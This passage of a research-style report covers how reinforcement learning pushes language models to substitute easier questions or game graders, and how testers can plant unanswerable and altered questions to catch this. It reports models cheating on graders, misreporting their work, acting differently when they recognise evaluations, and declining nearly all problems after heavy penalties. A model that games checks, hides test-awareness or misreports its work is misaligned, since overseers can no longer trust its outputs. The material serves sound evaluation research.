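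The runs followed this pattern, with honesty falling early and then at least partly recovering. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder's honesty fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and recovered to only 39% by step 100. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 65% to 7% and reached 49% by step 200. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen coder on buggy programs alone, which removes κ, honesty was 92% at step 10, compared with 26% in the mixed run. On two-level Datalog, honesty dipped mildly, from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%. A developer who judges a reward by its first few dozen steps could easily reject one that works.

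Raising the reward for the honest verdict can do harm, although the simple comparison suggests it can only help, because training on buggy programs also affects the verdict on correct ones. From couplings measured before training, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that models would start calling correct programs buggy above a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, close to their starting rates of 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct. A model trained without the correct programs did worse, calling none of them correct by step 30.

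Since honesty rises from the start only above 2.1 and the harm begins near 2.2, almost no payoff for the code task avoids both problems. Bottman and Oblomkov propose changing the payoff during training instead. They trained a two-level Datalog model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, which raised p from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the payoff to a level that would have given a ratio of 0.95 at the original p but gave 1.06 at the improved one. The model stayed 89–99% honest, whereas models trained at the lower payoff from the start had fallen to between 6% and 48% before recovering. This was a single run, but it illustrates why p should be measured on the current model.

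### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every puzzle derivable might no longer be able to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. To find out, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted it to the two-level Datalog model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed. Given a random derivable puzzle and a random underivable one, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time.

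The probe's scores had shifted, however, so with its original cutoff it called 55–98% of the underivable puzzles derivable, much as the models did. The activations still contained the distinction between derivable and underivable puzzles, so the collapse was not simply a loss of that information. The probe does not show that the model uses the information or intends to deceive anyone.

### Applying the ratio to another training run

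Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted each group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four easier responses that each get a reward of 0.95 and four attempts that each get 1 if they pass. If all four attempts pass, their advantages add up to +0.1 without the division and +4 with it, because the rewards in the group barely differ. If one attempt fails, the easier responses' advantages add up to +0.4 without the division and +1.24 with it. The division gives extra weight to groups in which every attempt passes.

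This helps honest work when p is high. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, when r equals b, the threshold for their two-level Datalog model would drop from about 1 to 0.77, but they did not train a model to check. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar result for a simplified one-step model with groups of eight. If attempts succeed at least 75% of the time, training favours them whenever b is smaller than r. When attempts rarely succeed, many groups contain none that pass, and the easier responses in those groups receive the full standardised advantage however small b is. Lowering b may then have less effect than pr/b suggests.

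p measures how often the grader accepts an honest attempt, which can be lower than how often the attempt is correct. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and the grader had rejected them mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. If the grader rejects careful attempts for these reasons more often than it rejects the easier response, its strictness about format favours the easier response. A tester can measure p by sampling honest attempts from the model and running the actual grader on them.

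Even a carefully measured ratio is best treated as a rough forecast for a large model. Each code run used one seed, and Bottman and Oblomkov point out that nobody has tested the threshold at larger scale or on open-ended tasks. Responses to their tasks also fall cleanly into two kinds, but someone training a model to write research reports would first have to decide which reports count as attempts at the question asked.

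### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, avoid that decision by sorting responses according to their outcome. A response is correct (G), an accepted error (H) or rejected (N), and the first two earn the same reward. If q is the share of accepted responses that are errors, they prove that training increases q exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

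Each s is a list with one number per weight in the model. It gives the direction of the weight change that raises the log-probability of that group of responses fastest. The dot product is positive when two directions point broadly the same way, and the double bars denote the length of a difference.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q. The more accepted errors a model already produces, the more of them training rewards. The first term, leakage, measures whether the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. Positive leakage speeds up the growth of accepted errors, while negative leakage opposes it and can outweigh the hack bias.

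In one simulation, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the tipping point was q = 0.25. When q started at 0.1, both reward and correctness rose. When it started at 0.3, correctness rose at first and then declined while reward kept rising. When it started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

As the run from 0.3 suggests, errors can make up a growing share of accepted responses without correct answers immediately becoming less common. Suppose a grader accepts 50% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 90% and the error share to two-fifths, 54% of all responses are correct. If the error share rises to three-fifths instead, only 36% are.

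The earlier result about equal reward is a special case of the growth condition. Suppose the model cannot predict which honest attempts will pass, so that successful and failed attempts have the same direction and s_G = s_N. Leakage is then zero, and only hack bias remains. As long as some attempts fail, accepted errors become more common whenever the model produces any.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs. However, the researchers had first trained the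 model on examples that included copied hints, and 56% of accepted responses were already wrong when GRPO began. The experiment therefore shows training amplifying a shortcut that was already common, but not how a model would discover one.

The growth condition assumes a grader that never changes and never rejects a correct response, and training that follows the exact average reward in infinitely small steps. It also describes only the current moment, since all the quantities in it change as the model learns. The language-model runs did not meet the assumption about steps, but reward still rose as correctness fell.

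### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot detect wrong responses accepted by the grader from the training logs alone. They compare two possible worlds with the same grader, prompts and starting model. In one, every response the grader accepts is correct, while in the other some accepted responses are wrong. Training uses only the grader's scores, which are identical in both worlds, so with the same random choices it samples the same responses and makes the same updates. The logs are therefore identical too, and any test that uses only the logs gives the same result in both worlds.

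Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong is not enough to identify them from the record. However the accepted responses divide into right and wrong, swapping the labels would leave the record unchanged. A method that uses only the record would therefore give a particular response the same label in both cases, and be wrong in one of them. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. That guarantee requires outside information about correctness, such as audits of some responses.

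The record in this proof includes the full text of every response, so the limit comes from the method's lack of information about the task. Someone who knows what a correct answer requires can read the same responses and rule out one of the two worlds. A reward curve can't rule out either, because it can rise in the same way whether the model is improving or substituting an easier question.

### Difficulty in training and in surveys

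Krosnick's theory predicts more substitution on harder tasks because hard questions take respondents more effort. The pr/b ratio predicts the same because hard questions lower p. Graders can lower p further by rejecting correct answers. One grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, ten times at each of five levels of difficulty. Each game had two planted ways to cheat, a hidden solution and a logical bug. Cheating increased with difficulty for most of the models and games. This fits both accounts, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them because it did not follow the models through training. Looking up a hidden solution is also closer to tampering than to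 question substitution.

A more able model has a higher p, but its ability may help it find the easier response as well as answer the question asked. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2022 finding by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that more capable systems could exploit a faulty reward more.

The two accounts differ most clearly on easy questions. A respondent who satisfices because a question is hard has no reason to do so on an easy one, but training can spread a response from hard problems to easy ones. In the mathematics task, Bottman and Oblomkov set the penalty for wrong answers at four times its threshold value in two runs. After training, both models declined at least 99% of held-out problems, including every one that the starting model had solved in all eight tries. Difficulty still mattered for a model trained with the penalty only 25% above the threshold. It declined 11% of the problems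 that the starting model had solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the rest.

The reverse can happen when training rewards only success. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that a long shot is then always better than a safe fallback, so training encourages the model to guess on problems beyond its ability. They also found that simply adding an intermediate reward for the fallback was brittle. A tester should therefore try questions across the whole range of difficulty, including some that the model answered reliably before training.

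## Planting questions whose answers are known

A tester cannot tell from a training log which accepted responses are wrong, so they have to get the right answers from another source. Survey researchers have a similar problem, because a careless answer to an opinion question looks like any other opinion. They hide a few questions with known right answers among the real ones. These attention checks work fairly well on people, but current language models pass nearly all of them. A useful check for such a model has to test something the training grader did not cover.

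### Attention checks in surveys

A directed-response item, such as "Select 'disagree' on this line", tells the respondent which answer to give. Kung et al. (2018) report that these items have been very successful at screening out careless respondents. A bogus item is a statement, such as "I was born on 30 February", that has only one sensible response.

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced a longer kind of check. The participant sees a title, a block of instructions and a list of sports, so the page looks like a question about favourite activities. The instructions are to ignore the list and click on the title. Anyone who skips the instructions and ticks sports fails the check.

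In a paper version, participants had to write "I read the instructions" on the page. Among 336 Stanford students considering a degree in psychology, 17.5% failed. So did 28.7% of 87 students without that interest, and 14.0% of 57 similar students who filled in the survey under supervision. At New York University, 46% of 213 participants failed an on-screen version. About 7% of more than 1,000 undergraduates failed even a much simpler check, which asked them to click a blue circle and leave a rating scale alone.

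One check is not enough to classify a respondent. A person clicking at random passes a directed-response item with five options one time in five, but passes three such items only one time in 125. Attention to one instruction may also not carry over to others. Oppenheimer and colleagues assume that it does, and advise making the check resemble the rest of the survey to make that assumption safer.

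Researchers often exclude people who fail the check, which can reveal an effect but shrinks the sample. Before the check, the New York participants had said how much they would pay for a soda from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people offer more at the resort. The full sample showed no such effect, but those who passed offered $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. The exclusion removed nearly half the participants, and perhaps a type of person who does not care where a soda comes from.

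To test that possibility, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 144 people, in which anyone who failed the check had to repeat it until they passed. Of the 50 who failed at first, 35 passed on the second try, and all had passed by the fifth. After passing, these 50 people offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else. Inattention therefore explains the missing effect better than a difference in taste, although people who fail the check might still differ in education or culture.

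A check can also change how people answer later questions. In 2015, David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that people who had just taken an instructional manipulation check thought more carefully about tricky reasoning problems. The effect may not extend to ordinary survey questions. Hauser et al. (2016) put the check before or after questions whose answers are known to depend on context, and its position made no difference. Their samples gave them at least an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

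Testers mostly give models reasoning problems, so they should take the 2015 result seriously. They can avoid the effect by putting each item in a new conversation, if the model has no memory of earlier ones. Excluding failures makes no sense here, because testers are looking for failures.

### Why current models pass

Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built an AI agent that fills in online surveys as a human would. In Westwood (2025), *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the agent passed 99.8% of attention checks over 6,000 trials. The checks included instructions to follow, logic puzzles, and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose a respondent that isn't human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the survey platform Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, reply that Westwood overstates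 the danger to surveys by treating separate risks as one. Their objection is about the future of surveys, so it doesn't matter to a tester auditing a model, who needs only the pass rate.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, write that language models answer typical attention checks arguably better than people do. The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* describes how satisficing has changed. A bored respondent in 2016 gave every item the same rating and typed a few words, while one in 2026 can have an AI agent submit a polished paragraph. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that most detectors of machine-written text did little better than chance once an agent imitated a particular person across a whole survey.

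These results are weak evidence about question substitution, because a directed-response item tests a skill that developers train for. A model that selects "disagree" when told to may still ignore a patient's kidney results if nothing in training depended on them. The grader in the drug example scored only patients for whom one of the four drugs was right. A useful planted item would describe a patient whose kidney function and allergies rule out all four drugs. The right response is that none of them is suitable, and a model that names the usual drug fails in a way that its training could not have corrected.

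### Using the human pass rate as a threshold

Ordinary checks can still catch small models whose answers don't depend on the content of the questions. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a moral questionnaire to six open-weight models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Two of its 32 items are controls. In the English original, one asks how relevant someone's being good at maths is to right and wrong, and the other states that it is better to do good than to do bad.

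Models answered two items on a scale from 1 to 6, and passed if they gave 3 or less on the maths item and 4 or more on the other item. Andersen and Dichas calculated each model's chance of passing both from the probabilities it gave to the six digits. Of 1,282 Norwegian respondents, 92.2% had passed by the same rule, so Andersen and Dichas kept only models that passed at least that often.

Three of the six models cleared the threshold. Some of those that failed had average scores close to the human averages because they gave middling answers to everything. Without the control items, they could have seemed the most human-like models in the study.

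One of the three successes was also doubtful. Qwen3-8B passed 99% of the time when 1 meant "low", but only 30% when the researchers reversed the scale so that 1 meant "high". It apparently chose digits regardless of their labels. A tester should therefore present each check in at least two formats.

No model in any version of the one-item-at-a-time test passed between 37.2% and 93.8% of the time, so any threshold in that range would give the same results. The scoring rule matters more, because only 33% of the human respondents would have passed if a pass had required the extreme answers, 1 and 6. The prompt matters too, because at least one model that had ignored the content of the questions began to respond to it when asked to answer as a Norwegian adult. Just as the New York participants failed only until someone made them read, a model that fails a check under one prompt may not fail it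 under another.

### Unanswerable problems before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, planted more demanding questions. They took 40,307 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some so that the answer could not be determined. It might delete a necessary fact, make one vague, or add a condition that cannot hold.

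In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number is to be found. It is 7. The altered problem leaves out "starting with 1". A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits, since the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 have the right average, but so do the numbers from 1 to 69 without 7. The model had answered the related question of which number was erased if there were 18 numbers to begin with.

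Shi and colleagues trained four models by reinforcement learning on the ordinary problems. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. But a correct answer earned 1 and any other reply, including "I don't know", earned 0, so guessing gave the model a better chance of reward.

After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions on all three test sets. On one set of human-written problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. Even before training, the models refused at most about a fifth of the questions on average, so training strengthened an existing tendency to answer them.

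The researchers then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the two kinds of training. Its factual questions include "where are all aliens located?". The last column gives accuracy on 40 answerable competition problems.

| Model | Unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Answerable competition problems solved |
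|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable problems but lost some accuracy. The smallest model barely learned to decline the mathematics problems but still lost ten points of accuracy, so refusals cannot explain all of the loss. On an easier set of 500 problems, accuracy didn't change for three of the models and fell by three points for Llama.

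The proportion of unanswerable problems also mattered. When it was 30%, the smallest model's average refusal rate on unanswerable problems rose to about 90%. When it was 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The two instruction-tuned models often learned to decline within 50 training steps. The simplest explanation is that they could already spot many of the gaps but had lacked a reason to mention them. Refusal rates cannot confirm this because they don't distinguish a model that fails to notice a missing fact, which is a plain error, from one that notices and silently fills it in, which is question substitution. Shi and colleagues also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as a refusal, so a model that wrote "there is not enough information" there would have counted as having answered.

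The results for factual questions are harder to interpret than those for mathematics. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment does not rule out that the trained models were declining factual questions of every kind.

These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their refusal rates don't show how current reasoning models behave. Evidence from other kinds of impossible tasks is not reassuring. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that kept trying to cheat on a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. That was closer to tampering than to question substitution, and AISI presents it as a stand-out case. Anyone who wants to know how a particular current model handles unanswerable problems will have to test it with planted ones.

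### Writing the items

From the list of requirements that the grader does not check, the tester picks one that can be tested with a missing or contradictory fact. In the drug example, this could be the need to use the kidney results. The tester then plants an ordinary patient history in which those results are marked as pending. The model should answer that the choice of drug has to wait for the results, or state how the choice depends on them.

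It is easy to write a question that only looks unanswerable. Two of the researchers on the mathematics study reviewed a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and found about 13% of them faulty. A good safeguard is to write two complete versions of the planted question that agree with everything in it but have different answers. For the blackboard problem, these are the lists from 1 to 69 and from 27 to 44. In the medical question, the patient might have healthy kidneys in one version and failing kidneys in the other, with a doctor confirming that the best drug differs. If nobody can write such a pair, the missing fact may not affect the answer.

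Each planted item also needs answerable partners, because a model that declines everything would get a perfect score if every question were unanswerable. Blanket refusal can happen, as Bottman and Oblomkov found when they trained models with a heavy penalty for wrong answers. One partner restores the missing fact. Another leaves out something irrelevant, such as the patient's occupation, so that a model that declines whenever a history looks incomplete will fail.

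The tester reports a separate refusal rate for each kind of item. Suppose one model declines 90% of the unanswerable items and 5% of the answerable ones, and another declines 90% and 85%. The first model can tell the two kinds apart, while the second has mostly learned to decline.

Some responses to the unanswerable items point out the missing information, some state an assumption to fill it in, as in "if there are 18 numbers, the answer is 37", and the rest give an answer without mentioning that anything is missing. Only this last group can contain question substitution. A person or a grading model has to read the whole response to tell the last two groups apart, since their final answers may be the same.

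It is hard to decide whether to tell the model that it may decline. Without permission, a model might reasonably assume that every problem in a mathematics test has an answer and look for the most likely missing condition. With permission, that assumption is no longer reasonable, but the prompt also hints at what is being tested. Running the items with and without permission shows how much the hint matters.

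The rarer the failure a tester wants to catch, the more items the test needs. If a model silently fills the gap one time in ten, a test with 20 planted items will miss the problem about 12% of the time, and one with 50 items about 0.5% of the time. The items should also stay out of training. Once a developer rewards a model for spotting deleted facts, more items of that kind measure how well it learned to spot them, and the tester needs a different kind of gap to look for other failures.

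### Models that recognise a test

A planted question works only if the model treats it like an ordinary task. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), citing AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A tester therefore cannot assume that a planted question will go unnoticed. The figure does not show that the model concluded each time that it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. It also does not show how often a model would become suspicious of a single mathematics problem with a missing fact.

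The absence of such a remark proves little, though. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes how often a model recognises a test from how much that recognition changes its behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in a set of behavioural audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

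Experiments on the effect itself have given different results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning or a restriction. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its success rate rose substantially when it was told the evaluation's correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one.

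By contrast, a single announcement had a large effect on one model in a LessWrong post, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task contained a planted opportunity to cheat, and the experiment added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative, and the comparison used one environment. The results of the two experiments may also be compatible, since a line about measuring behaviour reveals some of the test's purpose.

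If purpose is what matters, planted items should be rare among ordinary tasks and have the same format. Twenty consecutive problems with missing facts would make the purpose obvious. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended a similar match in format, but their reason was to make the check representative of the other questions.

The tester can also measure the effect by running the same items with and without a sentence that explains their purpose. If the results barely differ, recognition probably matters little for those items. If the results improve a lot with the sentence, the model can spot the gaps but does not always do so unprompted. In that case, the score without the sentence may also be too good, because the model could have guessed the purpose in some runs.

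Recognizing an evaluation may also make a model look worse than it is. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. A model that suspects a trick might decline a problem it could have solved, which is another reason to include the answerable partners.

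Testers should also include tasks whose graders have flaws that nobody planted. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt models. But when peralice gave it a task from a public benchmark, with the target raised to make success difficult, it exploited real weaknesses in the grader. Some of its cheating in the planted environments was also easy to miss, because the model reported using slightly different numbers from those in its code. Testers should therefore compare a model's account of its work with the work itself.

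## Altering familiar questions so that the two answers differ

A tester can take a question the model has probably seen many times and change a few words so that the original answer becomes wrong. If the model still gives that answer, it has probably answered the original question. Because the altered question has an ordinary answer, it is less conspicuous than a question with no answer, which a model may recognize as a test.

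### Building a matched pair

In the drug example, the original might be a well-known exam case in which the patient has healthy kidneys and the usual drug, B, is right. The altered version gives the patient failing kidneys, which makes C right. The length, topic, four options and closing question stay the same, so they cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

The answer to the original question has to be clearly wrong for the altered version, and people who know the field should agree on what the altered question means. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*, and revised the wording whenever a model gave a logically valid answer they had not intended.

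A useful third version is a paraphrase of the original question that keeps the same right answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does. A model that relies on memory should keep its old answer even when the meaning changes, and may fail when only the wording does.

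Changing only the numbers is a weaker test, because it catches a memorised answer but leaves the familiar method valid. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in each of 346 textbook problems five times. None of the 16 model configurations they tested became significantly less accurate. The researchers did find failures when they changed a condition that the usual method depends on.

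### Counting the answers that match the original

The basic measure is the share of wrong answers to altered versions that equal the original's right answer:

match share = wrong answers equal to the original's right answer ÷ all wrong answers

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 altered questions wrong, and 32 of those 40 answers would have been right for the original questions. The match share is 80%. If each question has four options, a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match on only about 13 of the 40. *MatheMagic* (2025) makes a similar comparison after changing the rules of arithmetic. It counts the answers that would be right under the ordinary rules, and finds more of them than chance would produce, even from larger models.

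The match share can mislead when a model makes few errors. A model that gets only three altered questions wrong, and gives the original's answer each time, has a match share of 100%. The tester should therefore also report matches as a share of all altered questions, which is 32% for the first model and 3% for the second. It also makes sense to leave out pairs whose original question the model cannot solve, since it can hardly repeat an answer it doesn't have.

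Even a high match share does not show that familiarity caused the errors. The altered questions might be difficult, and the original's answer might be the mistake anyone would make. To check, the tester writes control pairs with the same structure, alteration and difficulty, but a story the model has never seen. The tester can follow *Beyond Memorization* (2026), which puts logic puzzles with the same structure into three famous stories, such as the one about children with muddy faces, and four new ones, such as a safety inspection.

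If the model in the example gets 8 of 100 altered control questions wrong, difficulty accounts for roughly 8 of its 40 errors on the altered familiar questions, and familiarity is the most likely explanation for the other 32. If it gets 38 of the controls wrong, questions of this kind are hard for it. The tester can also calculate a match share for the controls, using the answer to each control's unaltered version. A share near 80% would mean that the model tends to make this mistake whether or not it knows the original question.

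### The Riddle Riddle

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 30 matched pairs of original and altered riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every question ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults answered six questions each, on paper and with no time limit.

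| | Originals answered correctly | Altered versions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People did better when the trick was removed from the riddles, while every model did worse. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, the models looked for wordplay or a hidden meaning where the plain reading was enough. People made the opposite mistake, reading the riddle too literally, in 57.6% of their errors on the originals.

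The comparison is uneven because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had probably seen many of the originals. The 90.8% figure is also not a match share, because a model that looks for a trick may invent a new one instead of repeating the one in the original riddle.

The researchers changed their scoring rule after seeing the responses. They had planned to accept one answer per question, but some questions had several good answers. For instance, the cowboy could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday and left that morning. The table uses the new, more permissive rule, which raised people's score on the originals from 36.7% to 50.5%. Models did worse on the altered versions under both rules.

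Some pairs are also flawed because the list of accepted answers for the altered question includes the answer to the original. For the cowboy who leaves on Monday, the permissive rule still accepts that the horse is called Sunday. In the original version of another pair, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth, and he can save himself by saying "I'll be hanged". The altered version frees him for telling the truth, but the old answer still counts as correct. A tester can't tell from such an answer which version the model answered, so anyone reusing the set should rewrite or drop these pairs.

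### Recall from pretraining

Before reinforcement learning, a model is pretrained to predict a vast amount of text, in which famous riddles and their solutions appear many times. The model may therefore answer an altered riddle with the original's solution because it memorized that solution in pretraining, regardless of what later training rewarded.

Fascendini and colleagues tested for such memories by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, the most of any model. Models that reproduced more riddles also tended to solve more of the originals (a rank correlation of .88 across the nine models). For a given riddle, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving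 the altered version.

However, a model can remember the original riddle and still solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35%. The paper does not explain the difference.

None of the models responded in an extended-reasoning mode, which is the mode reinforcement learning has done most to develop. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recall from pretraining than about reinforcement learning.

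Recall can also affect tests based on mathematics problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used a completion check, which tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on full and shortened questions from MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. The model answered 72.2% correctly when given the full text and 41.2% when given only the first 40%. Few problems can be solved from less than half their wording, so many of the correct answers to the shortened questions probably came from memory.

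A tester can run the same check on the original questions before altering them. If most of the matches come from questions the model can recite, recall is the more likely cause. But showing what reinforcement learning added requires comparing the same model before and after that training.

### An earlier result on reasoning models

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length on a set of altered problems called ReasoningTrap. For the mathematical part, a language model proposed five altered versions of each of 220 problems from competitions and MATH-500, each with an unusual condition that changed the solution. A second model and a human reviewer cut the 1,100 proposals to 84.

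Another 80 items are classic puzzles that a small change makes trivial. One is based on Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each pair keeps producing new pairs and the total follows the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. In the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and computed the Fibonacci numbers.

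A model can fail such an item by missing the new condition or by recognizing it but not following it. To separate these cases, Jang and colleagues used a grading model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the condition. They then calculated accuracy only for the responses that did. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer.

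| Altered items | Model | Noticed the condition | Correct, among those that noticed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | Qwen2.5 | 76% | 59% | 46% |
| | QwQ | 82% | 49% | 42% |
| MATH-500 problems | Qwen2.5 | 70% | 56% | 41% |
| | QwQ | 71% | 48% | 35% |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5 | 73% | 41% | 30% |
| | QwQ | 98% | 39% | 38% |

On the mathematics, QwQ noticed the condition at least as often as Qwen2.5 but obeyed it less, by 8 to 10 points, with a margin of error of 6 to 8 points on each figure. On the puzzles, QwQ did slightly worse among responses that noticed the condition but clearly better overall, because Qwen2.5 missed the condition in a quarter of its responses and the stricter measure leaves those out. A tester should report both columns, because the choice between them can reverse the ranking.

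The check for noticing is also imprecise. The grading model was told to judge whether part of the response resembled any step of the correct solution, so the check can pass a response when the model missed the condition and fail one when the model noticed it.

Jang and colleagues found a larger difference in Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. It solved 68% of the puzzles with reasoning off and 37% with it on. Limiting reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on altered competition problems from 30% to 51% but cut accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%, so shorter reasoning is not a general remedy.

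The failures fell into three kinds. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps reinterpreting a condition that was clear. In "input distrust", it treats the condition as a typing error or a bad translation. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only part of the question. Input distrust counts as question substitution only if the final answer conceals it.

Some distrust of an altered problem is reasonable, since a person who types a famous problem with one detail changed may have misremembered it. To remove this reason for distrust, Jang and colleagues added a hint that the problem contained no errors and that the model had to follow it as written. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered competition problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint's wording. Distrust of the question may therefore explain some of the failures, but most of them remained after the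 hint was added.

Faulty items may explain another part. Of the six mathematical examples printed in the paper, three have something wrong with them:

- One solution includes x = −1, which would mean dividing by zero.
- Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction, although (2·3·5 − 1·4·6) ÷ (7·8·9) meets the conditions and equals 1/84.
- The third asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so no least value exists.

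Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) reused the set in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*. They dropped ambiguous, ill-defined and near-duplicate items, leaving 52 of the 84 mathematical problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles.

Measuring how often the model gave the original question's answer would have reduced the effect of errors in the answer key, because an answer marked wrong by a faulty key will seldom match the original's. Jang and colleagues instead measured the share of paragraphs in the model's reasoning that resembled the original's solution more than the altered question's. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until that share reached about 40%, then fell sharply.

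### Newer reasoning models

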